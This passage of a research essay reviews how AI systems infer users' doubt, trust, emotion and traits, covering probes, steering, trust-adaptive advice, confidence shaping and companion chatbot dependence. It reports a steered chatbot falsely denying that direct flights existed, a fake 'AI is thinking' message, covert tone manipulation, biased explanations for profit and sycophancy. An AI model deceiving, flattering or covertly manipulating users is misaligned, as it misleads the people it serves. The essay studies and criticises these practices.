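- share of flags that are right: 138 / (138 + 253) ≈ 35%

So about two in three flags would be false alarms, even though the detector labels 68% of turns correctly. Certain turns outnumber uncertain ones four to one, so a modest error rate among them produces more flags than the uncertain turns do.

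The same detector had a published average *precision* of 63.5%, where precision is the share of a given label's uses that are right. Equal recall would give an average precision of about 62.4%, so the assumption of equal recall is close but not exact. Two other splits, shown in the table below, fit both published averages. The last row applies the same arithmetic to another version, which Drummond and Litman trained on different recordings. That version had an average recall of 64.0% and an average precision of 73.4%.

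| Detector, per 1,000 turns | Uncertain turns found (of 202) | False alarms | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most varied training, equal recall assumed | 138 | 253 | 35% |
| Same detector, first split that fits both averages | 124 | 199 | 38% |
| Same detector, second split that fits both averages | 196 | 481 | 29% |
| Version with higher precision | 67 | 41 | 62% |

Drummond and Litman set the training to penalise missed uncertain turns heavily, which produced the split with 481 false alarms. The version in the last row is right more often when it flags a turn, but it misses two-thirds of the uncertain turns. With these signals and this amount of data, a designer could have few false alarms or few missed students, but not both. The second human judge in the kappa example would have found about 70% of the uncertain turns, and about 70% of that judge's flags would have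 been right.

Accuracy depended a good deal on the choice of training recordings. A detector trained only on the 2007 experiment, in which a person listened to the students, had an average recall of 54.6% on the later students, compared with 50% for random guessing. The program that ran live in 2008 was trained on those 2007 recordings. This is consistent with the group's explanation that its learning results were weak because the program missed too much doubt.

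A flag that is right 35% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the chance of doubt from 20% to 35%. Whether to act on it depends on what the system would do next. An unnecessary explanation of gravity wastes half a minute of a student's time, but wrongly telling a patient's family that the patient is confused could do real harm.

### What a chatbot holds about its user

The claim that chatbots form a model of their users without being designed to comes largely from TalkTuner, a prototype that Yida Chen and colleagues built in 2024 around Llama 2 Chat, an openly available language model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Chen and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A linear probe multiplies each number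 by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Language models generated the training conversations by role-playing users with known attributes, and the probes identified those attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy.

TalkTuner displayed these estimates beside the chat, and users could change them. To do this it used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state h while the model is writing:

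h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If v points from "high income" towards "low income", the model should answer as though the user were poorer. In one case, steering towards low income led the model to deny that direct flights existed when they did, which goes beyond suggesting something cheaper.

Nineteen people tried the system. After six turns of conversation, its estimates were right 78% of the time on average, well below the figures for simulated users. They were less accurate for women than for men, but with only 19 people that gap could easily be due to chance. Most participants wanted to see what the system had inferred about them, though some found it uncomfortable. Age and education are lasting traits, so inferring them reveals more about a person than inferring doubt about one answer, but these inferences are easy to check because most people can tell a researcher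 their age.

In October 2026 a reanalysis put the probe accuracies in doubt. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how well something much simpler would do. He calls the simpler method's score the *floor* and the best score that the full input allows the *ceiling*. What matters is how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

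Garg's baseline for TalkTuner was a classifier that only counted short sequences of text in the conversation, without using the language model's internals. It scored between 92% and 98%. All the probes that read user attributes scored within its margin of error, and the probes used for steering scored below it. The classifier did equally well with the user's messages alone, because someone playing a retired teacher, for example, mentions retirement and teaching.

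Garg also reanalysed probes that predict whether a statement is true, and these did much better. A text classifier trained on comparisons of numbers was at chance (49%) on Spanish–English translations, because nothing it had learned about wording carried over. The probes reached 97% on the same test, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier and perfect accuracy. TalkTuner's probes could be tested in a similar way. When Garg trained his text classifier on conversations generated by one language model and tested it on conversations generated by another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. If the probes stayed near 95% on that test, it would be evidence that they detect something beyond wording.

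As Garg concludes, the accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot has an internal model of its user. When the answer is in the text, a probe and a word counter can both succeed, whether or not the language model uses that information.

### What steering still shows

This criticism applies less to the steering results, because they concern what the model does when someone changes its hidden state. Word counts can predict that a user is poor, but they don't explain why steering makes the chatbot deny that a flight exists. In a related test described in *do llms change their minds about their users and know it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, steering a model towards the user's true age group made it more accurate when asked about the user's age, and steering it away made it less accurate. The direction therefore affects what the model reports about this particular user, as well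 as its general tone.

But an artificial push doesn't show what the model does on its own. The "low income" direction might mostly represent cheap travel, or the way people write to customers on a budget. Pushing along it would then change the advice even if the model had never estimated anyone's income in an ordinary conversation. To establish that the model uses such estimates on its own, researchers would need to find it estimating income in ordinary conversations and show that that same estimate affects its answers.

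*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract what a language model concludes about a user. The researchers use about 58,000 texts, some 27,000 of them real chatbot conversations and the rest adversarial prompts. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each text and record the probabilities it assigns to the answers, which they call its *beliefs*. A second copy of the model then receives the questions without the text, plus 128 numbers extracted from the first copy's hidden state. Training adjusts the extraction until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the first. The 128 numbers then represent the first copy's conclusions about the user, and researchers can read or alter them.

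In Llama 3.1, steering with the compressed numbers changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute to the intended value, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the hidden state and 13% for a random push. Steering with the compressed numbers also changed an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes. Someone who steers a model towards "low income" may therefore also change its estimate of the user's education or mood, which makes it harder to tell which inference altered the advice.

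Holmov and colleagues also tested probes trained in an older way, on prompts with an added explicit statement or stereotyped cue about the user. They scored the probes with *F1*, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on other prompts of the same kind, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the models' beliefs in natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. Both the drop and Garg's reanalysis suggest that high scores on artificial users are a poor guide to scores on real ones.

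The 13 attributes include the user's emotional state and trust in AI, which are closer to user states in the sense used here than age or income, but not how sure the user is of an answer. The trust estimate is also less specific than its name suggests. In all three models tested, the direction from "sceptical" to "trusting" nearly coincided with the directions from hostile to conversational and from malicious to harmless (average similarity 0.91, where 1 means identical). A user who politely doubts the chatbot's advice could therefore register as somewhat hostile, and a system that acted on the estimate would be responding to apparent hostility instead of doubt.

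The main limitation is that the method recovers a model's beliefs about its users, and nobody checked those beliefs against the users. A probe could accurately report a model's belief that a user is a man when the user is a woman. Holmov and colleagues warn that the beliefs may be inaccurate or stereotyped. When they averaged over all users, the models' default was a middle-income European man, apolitical and emotionally neutral, though the models were confident only that he meant no harm.

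### Emotional wording and a person's emotion

Several recent experiments find that language models represent emotion in text, but their high accuracies can mislead readers about how well a model reads a person's state. *TEMPER* (2026) took 900 reasoning problems and compared the originals with versions rewritten in emotional language, versions with the emotion removed again, and plain paraphrases. A linear probe on the hidden states of four models identified the emotional versions almost perfectly (F1 of about 1). Emotional wording also moved the hidden states three to four times as far as paraphrasing did. But the researchers had added the emotion to the problems, so the probe detected a style of writing, which a person can adopt without the feeling or avoid while feeling a great deal.

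Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that models arrange emotions along a small number of directions, and that this arrangement carried over to eight real-world datasets in five languages. The models therefore probably don't rely only on a list of English emotion words. The finding concerns emotion in text, though, and inferring what the writer feels requires separate evidence, such as the writer's own account.

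The most detailed work comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. They averaged the model's hidden states over each emotion's stories to get a direction for that emotion, then checked that the directions responded to more than wording. In one test, they changed only the number of milligrams of Tylenol that a user said they had taken for back pain. The emotion directions responded differently as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

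Sofroniew and colleagues also found two largely separate sets of directions in conversations, one for the current speaker's emotion and one for the other party's. So while Claude is replying, it can represent the user's apparent emotion separately from the tone of its own answer. However, the same directions appeared when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with Person 1 and Person 2, so they represent speakers' emotions in dialogue generally and aren't specific to the user.

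These emotion representations are also mostly local, meaning they represent the emotion that matters for the next stretch of text and don't keep a running record of how one person feels. The model can still, in effect, follow a user's mood through a conversation by looking back at earlier messages. But a developer who reads a "fear" direction at a single moment and stores the result as the user's emotional state would be treating a momentary reading as a lasting one. The reading might also reflect something the user is describing, or how the other speaker is likely to react.

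### Scoring the same call four times

Some systems ask a language model to score the user instead of using probes. Krzemińska and colleagues found most such scores unreliable. They divided 15 recorded call-centre conversations into 552 segments. Three models, GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each segment four times under identical conditions on emotion, engagement, communication style and other measures. Because the recordings were the same in every run, any change in a score came from the model.

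To quantify this, they used the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which compares how much scores differ between segments with how much they differ between repeated runs on one segment:

ICC for a single run = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

B is the variation between segments, W is the variation between runs on the same segment, and k is the number of runs. If B is five times W and there are four runs, the ICC is (5 − 1) / (5 + 3) = 0.5. Krzemińska and colleagues call an ICC from 0.5 up to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 up to 0.9 good, and 0.9 or above excellent.

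If a system averages all four runs, the formula becomes (B − W) / B, and the same scores have an ICC of 0.8. So a measure can be too noisy to guide a reply during a call but still useful to a manager reviewing thousands of calls afterwards. A live system could also run the model several times, but that would cost more and delay the reply.

Emotion was among the least stable categories. Its measures had an average single-run ICC of 0.50 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.45 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.78 with GPT-4o audio. With the Gemini models, the least stable emotion measures scored at or just below zero, meaning that two runs on the same segment differed about as much as runs on two different segments. Engagement measures were more stable, especially with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they averaged 0.99.

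Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be steadier. But between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, the average score for engagement measures rose from 0.67 to 0.99, while the average for personalisation measures, such as a caller's lasting preferences and style, fell from 0.98 to 0.85. A company that had validated its measures on Gemini 2.0 would have needed to test them again after upgrading.

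Stable scores are also easier to achieve than accurate ones. A model can give the same score every time and still be wrong, and the call-centre study could not check its scores because it had no record of what the callers felt. Models do well on some tests with known answers. Krzemińska and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Those tests reward general knowledge about emotions, but a model with that knowledge can still misjudge a particular caller who hides irritation behind politeness.

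### Whether there is a fact to find

A machine's estimate of a person's doubt about an answer can reasonably be checked against the person's own confidence rating and whether the answer is right. Estimates of emotion are harder to check. Many systems that recognise emotion from faces assume that each emotion has a characteristic expression, such as a scowl for anger. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this assumption and found it weak. People do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but they also express anger in many other ways and scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. An observer therefore can't reliably infer a feeling from a face alone.

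Later evidence from professional actors supports the same conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that other people had rated for 13 kinds of emotion. Actors should be good at producing standard expressions if they exist, but only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific ones. Viewers also judged the same faces differently when they read the scenario alongside the photograph. The actors were posing, and spontaneous expressions may differ, but one might have expected posing to exaggerate any standard expression.

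There is also serious evidence that faces carry information about feelings, and that some of it holds across cultures. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between emotional experiences. The researchers then measured which facial movements made up each dimension. These findings are compatible with the actors' results, because a pattern can be clear across tens of thousands of videos and still be a poor guide to what one person in one video is feeling. The call-centre scores were likewise more trustworthy as averages than as single readings.

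The usual test of emotion recognition partly hides how hard it is to know what someone feels. According to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*, normal adults correctly label about 80% of a standard set of photographs showing six emotions, where "correctly" means choosing the emotion the photograph is supposed to show. A machine that matched people on this test would have learned a convention about what faces mean, which is useful for understanding how others will see someone but is not the same as knowing what that person feels. *From seeing to showing* suggests that the long dominance of the theory of basic emotions may have encouraged research on how people perceive expressions. It is also easier to collect opinions about a photograph than to find out what the person in it felt.

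Better sensors might solve part of this problem, where a person has a definite feeling and the machine has too little evidence of it. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) argue in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that people show emotion through movements of the whole body in a particular setting, and that research has relied too much on a few fixed facial expressions. A system that used posture, movement and context should make fewer mistakes than one that used a single photograph of a face.

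Sometimes a person may have no definite feeling to identify. The woman with the pill bottles might be slightly worried, slightly annoyed at being watched and mostly thinking about breakfast. If asked whether she is anxious or angry, she could honestly say "not really" to both. A designer can often replace a bad question like this with one that has an answer, such as whether she would call herself anxious or whether she wants the label read out. This doesn't mean that emotions are unreal or that she could never be plainly afraid.

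Making a model choose from a fixed list hides the cases where no option fits. Holmov and colleagues gave their models six options for a user's emotional state, from neutral to excited, because a model answering freely might refuse, hedge or give an answer outside the list. That makes sense for studying what a model concludes. In a product, though, the refusals and hedges would be worth keeping, because they may be the only sign that none of the six options fits.

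## Over-reliance and advice that adapts to confidence or trust

A hesitant person is more likely to accept advice, whether it is good or bad. Suppose the woman in the kitchen reaches for the white bottle, wavers, and the robot tells her that the morning tablets are in the brown one. Her doubt helps her avoid a mistake if the robot has read the label correctly, but makes her more likely to swallow the wrong tablet if glare has made it misread the label. *Over-reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. A robot that could tell how sure she was might reduce both errors, or it might just become better at getting her to agree.

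### Why unsure people take advice

Taking advice when unsure is often sensible. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, model the choice with a threshold rule:

final answer = the person's own answer if c > τ, otherwise the AI's answer

Here c is the person's confidence, and τ is the level above which they stick to their own view. The rule describes what people do and leaves open where τ should be. For a question with two possible answers, we can calculate the best τ if we assume that the person is well calibrated and that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. Let a be the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the person is right and the AI wrong is c(1 − a), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − c)a. The first is larger whenever c is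 larger than a, so the best threshold is the AI's accuracy. Someone who is 60% sure and disagrees with an AI that is right 71% of the time has a 38% chance of being right, and should switch.

People can therefore go wrong by misjudging either their own chances or the AI's. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied both kinds of confidence. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and offered them advice that ChatGPT had written beforehand. Participants requested the advice for 81% of the events. Those who were less confident in their own planning, or more confident in the AI, requested advice more often and copied it more closely.

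The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each piece of advice. People who took the advice were less likely to notice the omission. Only 15% of their plans included the missing step, compared with 30% of plans written without advice. Their plans were still more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined the advice.

These participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may already have differed. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly gave advice to about half of 300 people. Those who received it included 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for the others. The gap was smaller than before, but this time the advice must have caused it.

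Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but their regression supports this only for people who started out less sure than average, who ended up slightly surer with advice than without it. Advice made no difference for people who started with average confidence, and it left those who started out surer slightly less sure. The effect was small (p = .042) and did not carry over to a later event that everyone planned alone. Still, it suggests that an unsure person can feel a little better about the result after receiving flawed advice.

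People are also poor at telling good advice from bad. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, an AI's wrong suggestions changed people's minds about as often as its right ones. The 108 participants answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had originally got right (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of the 481 answers they had got wrong (42%).

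### Matching the advice to the user's trust

If people sometimes rely too much on an AI and sometimes too little, an assistant could try to counter whichever error is more likely at the time. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with graduates answering school science questions and doctors choosing between four diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and then learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

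The AI in most of these experiments was simulated, so the researchers could set how often it was right. One version was well calibrated and 71% accurate, and another was overconfident and 64% accurate. The doctors worked only with the calibrated version, and on their own they were right 74% of the time.

The trust doctors reported in the AI after one problem predicted how they responded to its diagnosis on the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures come from 20 doctors, who saw roughly 170 wrong diagnoses in total. Because nobody assigned the doctors their levels of trust, a few very trusting doctors could account for much of the difference.

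The evidence for adapting is stronger, because it comes from comparing separate groups who used different versions of the assistant. In one version, whenever a user's trust fell below 5, the assistant added three or four sentences arguing for its answer. At those moments, under-reliance fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10% to 19%. In another version, whenever trust rose above 8, the assistant gave a *counter-explanation*, one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance then fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%.

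Srinivasan and Thomason added the two error rates together, because a drop in one would be no use if the other rose equally. The sum, which they called total inappropriate reliance, fell by up to 38% with supporting explanations and up to 36% with counter-explanations. An assistant that used both, each at the appropriate level of trust, did better than one that used either alone.

Timing also mattered. Doctors who saw a supporting explanation with every diagnosis made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Constant counter-explanations also helped less than occasional ones, and with the overconfident AI, highly trusting users did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation. By contrast, the fuller replies from the ship damage-control tutor helped only when every student received them. This is probably because the tutor's explanations were true. An explanation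 for a wrong diagnosis makes the mistake more convincing, which is a reason for an assistant that is often wrong to limit how often it gives explanations.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Users who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, to encourage them to read it. In a separate experiment on the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses without explanations. When trust was high, users had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer, and this reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, the screen showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared, although the AI was doing no extra processing. That message had little effect on reliance and did not improve accuracy.

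The last experiment replaced the simulation with a real language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model produced ten lines of reasoning for each question and gave the majority answer. When the user's trust was low, it showed reasoning for that answer. When trust was high, it showed reasoning for the other answer if any of the ten lines had reached it. Each version had 30 users.

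| Users' trust | Measure | Ordinary model | Model that adapted to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final decisions that were correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Even with the adaptive model, highly trusting users accepted more than two in five of its wrong answers. The model was very small by current standards. A more accurate one would leave users fewer errors to catch and make high trust more reasonable. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that a future system compare a user's trust with the AI's actual accuracy instead of treating all high trust as a problem.

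### When the system has to guess

In all these experiments, the users told the system how much they trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, using five methods. One of them keeps a running score that rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong:

Tₜ = r·xₜ + (1 − r)·Tₜ₋₁

Tₜ is the estimated trust after problem t, xₜ is 1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly old results fade. This is plausible, since people lose faith in an adviser who has just misled them. But on new users, the five methods' estimates had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust people reported, and no method had an F1 above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. An F1 of 0.5 could mean, for example, that a method finds half of the moments of high trust and is wrong in half of the cases it flags.

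Errors of this size could reverse the benefit. If the system mistook a user who doubts a correct diagnosis for a trusting one, it would give that user more reasons to doubt it. Nobody tested the adaptive explanations with estimated trust, so the gains in the table apply only to systems that ask users about their trust. The running score also requires the system to learn, soon after each answer, whether it was right. An assistant that suggests a diagnosis in a clinic may not find out for weeks, if ever.

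Better signals, such as what users say in conversation, may improve the estimates. But asking users about their trust takes only a few seconds, and Srinivasan and Thomason found that having to report it did not change how much people relied on the AI. Asking also lets users know that the system has this information. The researchers recommend telling users whenever an assistant is modelling their trust, a step that would be easy to forget if the assistant modelled it silently.

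A company can also use estimates of users' trust in ways that make over-reliance worse. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to clinicians might worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable for the mistakes. A company that earns a commission whenever someone follows its recommendation has the opposite incentive. It could keep showing supporting arguments to doubtful users but stop showing counter-explanations to trusting ones. Each user would see only ordinary explanations, but the company would be choosing when to show them in a biased way. The definitions of manipulation compared later differ on what would make this wrong.

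### Changing confidence to get a better decision

An assistant could also try to change people's self-confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues propose *self-confidence shaping*, which means moving self-confidence to whichever level would lead people to rely on the AI appropriately, rather than to the level that matches their accuracy.

Suppose an investor is right about 70% of the time, feels 70% sure of each prediction, and keeps her own answer whenever she is more than 60% sure. The AI she consults is right 80% of the time, so she ought to follow it when they disagree. Calibrating her confidence would not help, because it is already accurate. Shaping would push her confidence below 60%, and she would then make better decisions because of a false belief about herself. Showing her the AI's record instead might persuade her to raise her threshold without changing her confidence in her own predictions.

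Takayanagi and colleagues ran an experiment with 121 people in Britain to estimate the potential effects of shaping. Each participant read 20 short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered with a slider from −100 to 100, and the distance from zero counted as their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The table shows how often people switched when the AI disagreed with them.

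| Confidence in own prediction | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |

From these figures, the paper concludes that shaping can improve the performance of people working with an AI by "nearly 50%". The number comes from dividing the low-confidence rate by the high-confidence rate when the AI was right (41.2 / 27.9 = 1.48). But the researchers only compared decisions that people happened to make with low and high confidence. They never lowered anyone's confidence to see whether that made them switch more often. People may have been less confident about harder summaries, or people who are usually unsure may differ in other ways. Accepting correct advice 48% more often also doesn't mean making 48% more correct decisions.

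Suppose that shaping worked perfectly and made confident people behave exactly like unsure ones. Based on the table, they would accept right advice 13.3 percentage points more often, but they would also accept wrong advice 22.3 points more often. This would improve decisions overall only if the AI was right in more than about 63% of disagreements. If it was right in 80% of them, lowering everyone's confidence would produce about six more correct decisions per hundred disagreements.

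To get the full benefit in both columns, the system would have to lower people's confidence when the AI was right and raise it when the AI was wrong. But a system that knew when the AI was right could simply give the right answer. Takayanagi and colleagues call their figures a best case that assumes perfect control over confidence, which they describe as unrealistic. A more practical system would use averages. For instance, it could raise experts' confidence during the kind of market shock in which experts are usually right more often than the AI.

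Such a system would need to know how confident each person was. The researchers' best model predicted whether a person's confidence in a decision was above or below the median with 67% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Its inputs included the text of the summary and the person's demographic and financial details, so the prediction relied partly on what kind of person was deciding. At that accuracy, the system would misjudge confidence in roughly one decision in three, and could then reduce the confidence of someone who already had too little.

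The proposed method is to change the emotional tone of what people read. The researchers wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary with the same facts, and people were more confident after reading either emotional version than after the neutral one. But the correlation between the strength of the sentiment and confidence was only 0.22, so sentiment accounted for about 5% of the variation in confidence. Adjusting tone would also be strange in this task, because a more cheerful summary might make investors more likely to predict a rise as well as more confident in their prediction, and the tone of a company's managers is part of what investors want to know.

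### Lowering someone's confidence without telling them

Confidence shaping can be a form of *paternalism*, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. A system that secretly made a doctor less sure of a diagnosis would mainly be protecting the patient, so an investor risking her own savings is a clearer example. Suppose she is about to put them into a share because she feels 90% sure that it will rise, but her past predictions at that level of confidence were right only 60% of the time. She has read that most investors are overconfident but assumes that she is an exception. If the system gave her a duller version of the company summary, she might feel less certain and pay attention to a better forecast.

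The paternalist can say that this serves her own goal, since she wants to keep her savings. A warning might fail for the same reason that the article about overconfidence did. And the designer cannot avoid influencing her, because every summary has some tone. An experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) supports that last point. In it, 304 people rated how strongly they believed various claims before and after reading an AI's response. The response's level of detail and how confident it sounded both affected the ratings. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident ones also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but were less likely to make them change sides. The paternalist concludes that if some influence is inevitable, the designer should choose the kind that helps.

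One can accept that no tone is neutral and still object to a system that chooses a summary's tone to produce a certain level of confidence in the investor. A writer who tries to match the tone to the facts can fail, but readers can check the result against the original call. When the tone is chosen for its effect on the reader, two investors could get different accounts of the same company because the system was aiming for a different level of confidence in each. The investor also can't correct for an influence she doesn't know about. If she notices that she feels doubtful, she will reasonably take the doubt as evidence about the share or her own judgement, when the software caused it. She may then carry that mistaken lesson into decisions she makes without an AI.

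The objection is strongest against shaping. Lowering this investor's confidence from 90% to 60% would at least make her belief about herself more accurate, whereas lowering the confidence of the well-calibrated investor in the earlier example would replace a true belief with a false one. But even secret calibration is hard to justify when the system could do it openly. It could show her that, of the last forty predictions she felt 90% sure about, 24 were right. She would find that harder to dismiss than a general warning about investors, because it is about her own predictions.

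A useful test is whether a method would still work if the person knew about it. Counter-explanations pass because they give reasons that the user can examine and reject. A forced pause is annoying, but it also passes because it hides nothing. The "AI is thinking" message fails because it relies on people believing something false, and in the experiment it did not work even on those who believed it. People can also agree to a policy in advance without being told each time it is used. For example, an investor who asked her software to slow her down whenever she seemed overconfident would have no reason to object when it did so.

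The paternalist's best remaining argument is that secret shaping might prevent many more ruinous losses than an honest record does. If so, refusing to use it would leave some people worse off for the sake of a principle. Nobody can rule this out, because none of these experiments compared a secret method with an open one. But people who propose to mislead someone should have to show that it is necessary. So far they have only a weak correlation between tone and confidence, and a benefit that depends on assuming they can control confidence perfectly. An emergency does not change this much, because a robot that sees someone about to take a double dose can still openly tell them to stop, even if it has no time to show them their record.

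### Relying on a chatbot for comfort

People also rely on chatbots for company and reassurance, where over-reliance can't be measured by counting the wrong answers they accept. The signs of trouble are that people feel worse, see less of other people, or want to keep using the chatbot for reasons other than enjoyment or benefit. Responding to someone's feelings may help them, but it may also make them need the system more.

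*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest early trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation with a chatbot. Over four weeks, the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. An early version of the paper reported that voice and topic affected people's well-being. The revised version found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the earlier claims, which still circulate, should be dropped.

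People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used it, so heavy use could have made them lonelier, or lonely people could have used it more. Both could be true of the same person. The trial also compared different ways of using a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about how participants would have fared without one.

Averages may also miss the people most at risk. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated tools to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. A trial of about a thousand ordinary volunteers would include few such users.

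A larger British study did find that the chatbot's behavior affected people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used steering, the technique behind TalkTuner's controls, to make five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest talked about its own feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

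In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. The difference in attachment grew, however. Users of the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and that gap widened over the month. They also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. Moderate warmth had the largest effects, and the warmest version put some people off.

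Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to early signs of dependency. About 23% of participants showed it. Roughly one additional person developed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 among people who also discussed personal matters. The pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers over four weeks, not a diagnosis of addiction. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot when given the option, but users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than users of the cold ones.

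The warm chatbots made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation but did not improve their emotional health over a month. By then, the difference between users of warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. The study was large enough that a noticeable benefit would probably have shown up in the average, although a minority could still have benefited that much. People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference too small for most people to feel.

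Other studies only partly fit this picture. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, an exploratory five-week study of 149 people, attachment to AI also rose. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with other people, but this prediction alone cannot show which came first. By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Habit alone is a poor measure of harm, because people can form a habit of doing crosswords without anyone worrying about it.

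Conversations with companion chatbots show how someone can come to depend on one, though not how common such dependence is. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants repeatedly brought personal troubles to their companions, and one described the sadness of confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Another participant's romantic companion replied to her distress with expressions of care that may have deepened her reliance on it. Each reply looks kind in isolation, and a system trained on how users felt a minute later would learn to give more of them. Training on immediate approval can also distort what a chatbot says, a problem known as sycophancy.

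None of these trials tested a chatbot that detects sadness and changes its response. The closest evidence is the memory condition in Kirk and colleagues' study. People clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had little effect on attachment and none on mental health. Warmth affected attachment more than knowledge of the user did, and a chatbot can be warm to everyone without inferring anything. Inference could still make things worse if a system became warmest when it detected loneliness, though it could help if the system suggested calling a friend. A developer would have to ask people how they were doing after a month, as well as how they felt after each chat, to tell which was happening.

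## When a system's answers bend to the user's confidence or mood

Suppose the brown bottle is labelled "morning", and the woman in the kitchen reaches for the white one. The robot might read her the label slowly and gently if she sounds frightened, or just say "It's the brown one" if she sounds brisk. Either way, she learns which bottle is right. But if the robot agrees that the white one is probably fine because she sounds sure, or seems too upset to hear otherwise, her confidence or mood has changed what it presents as true.

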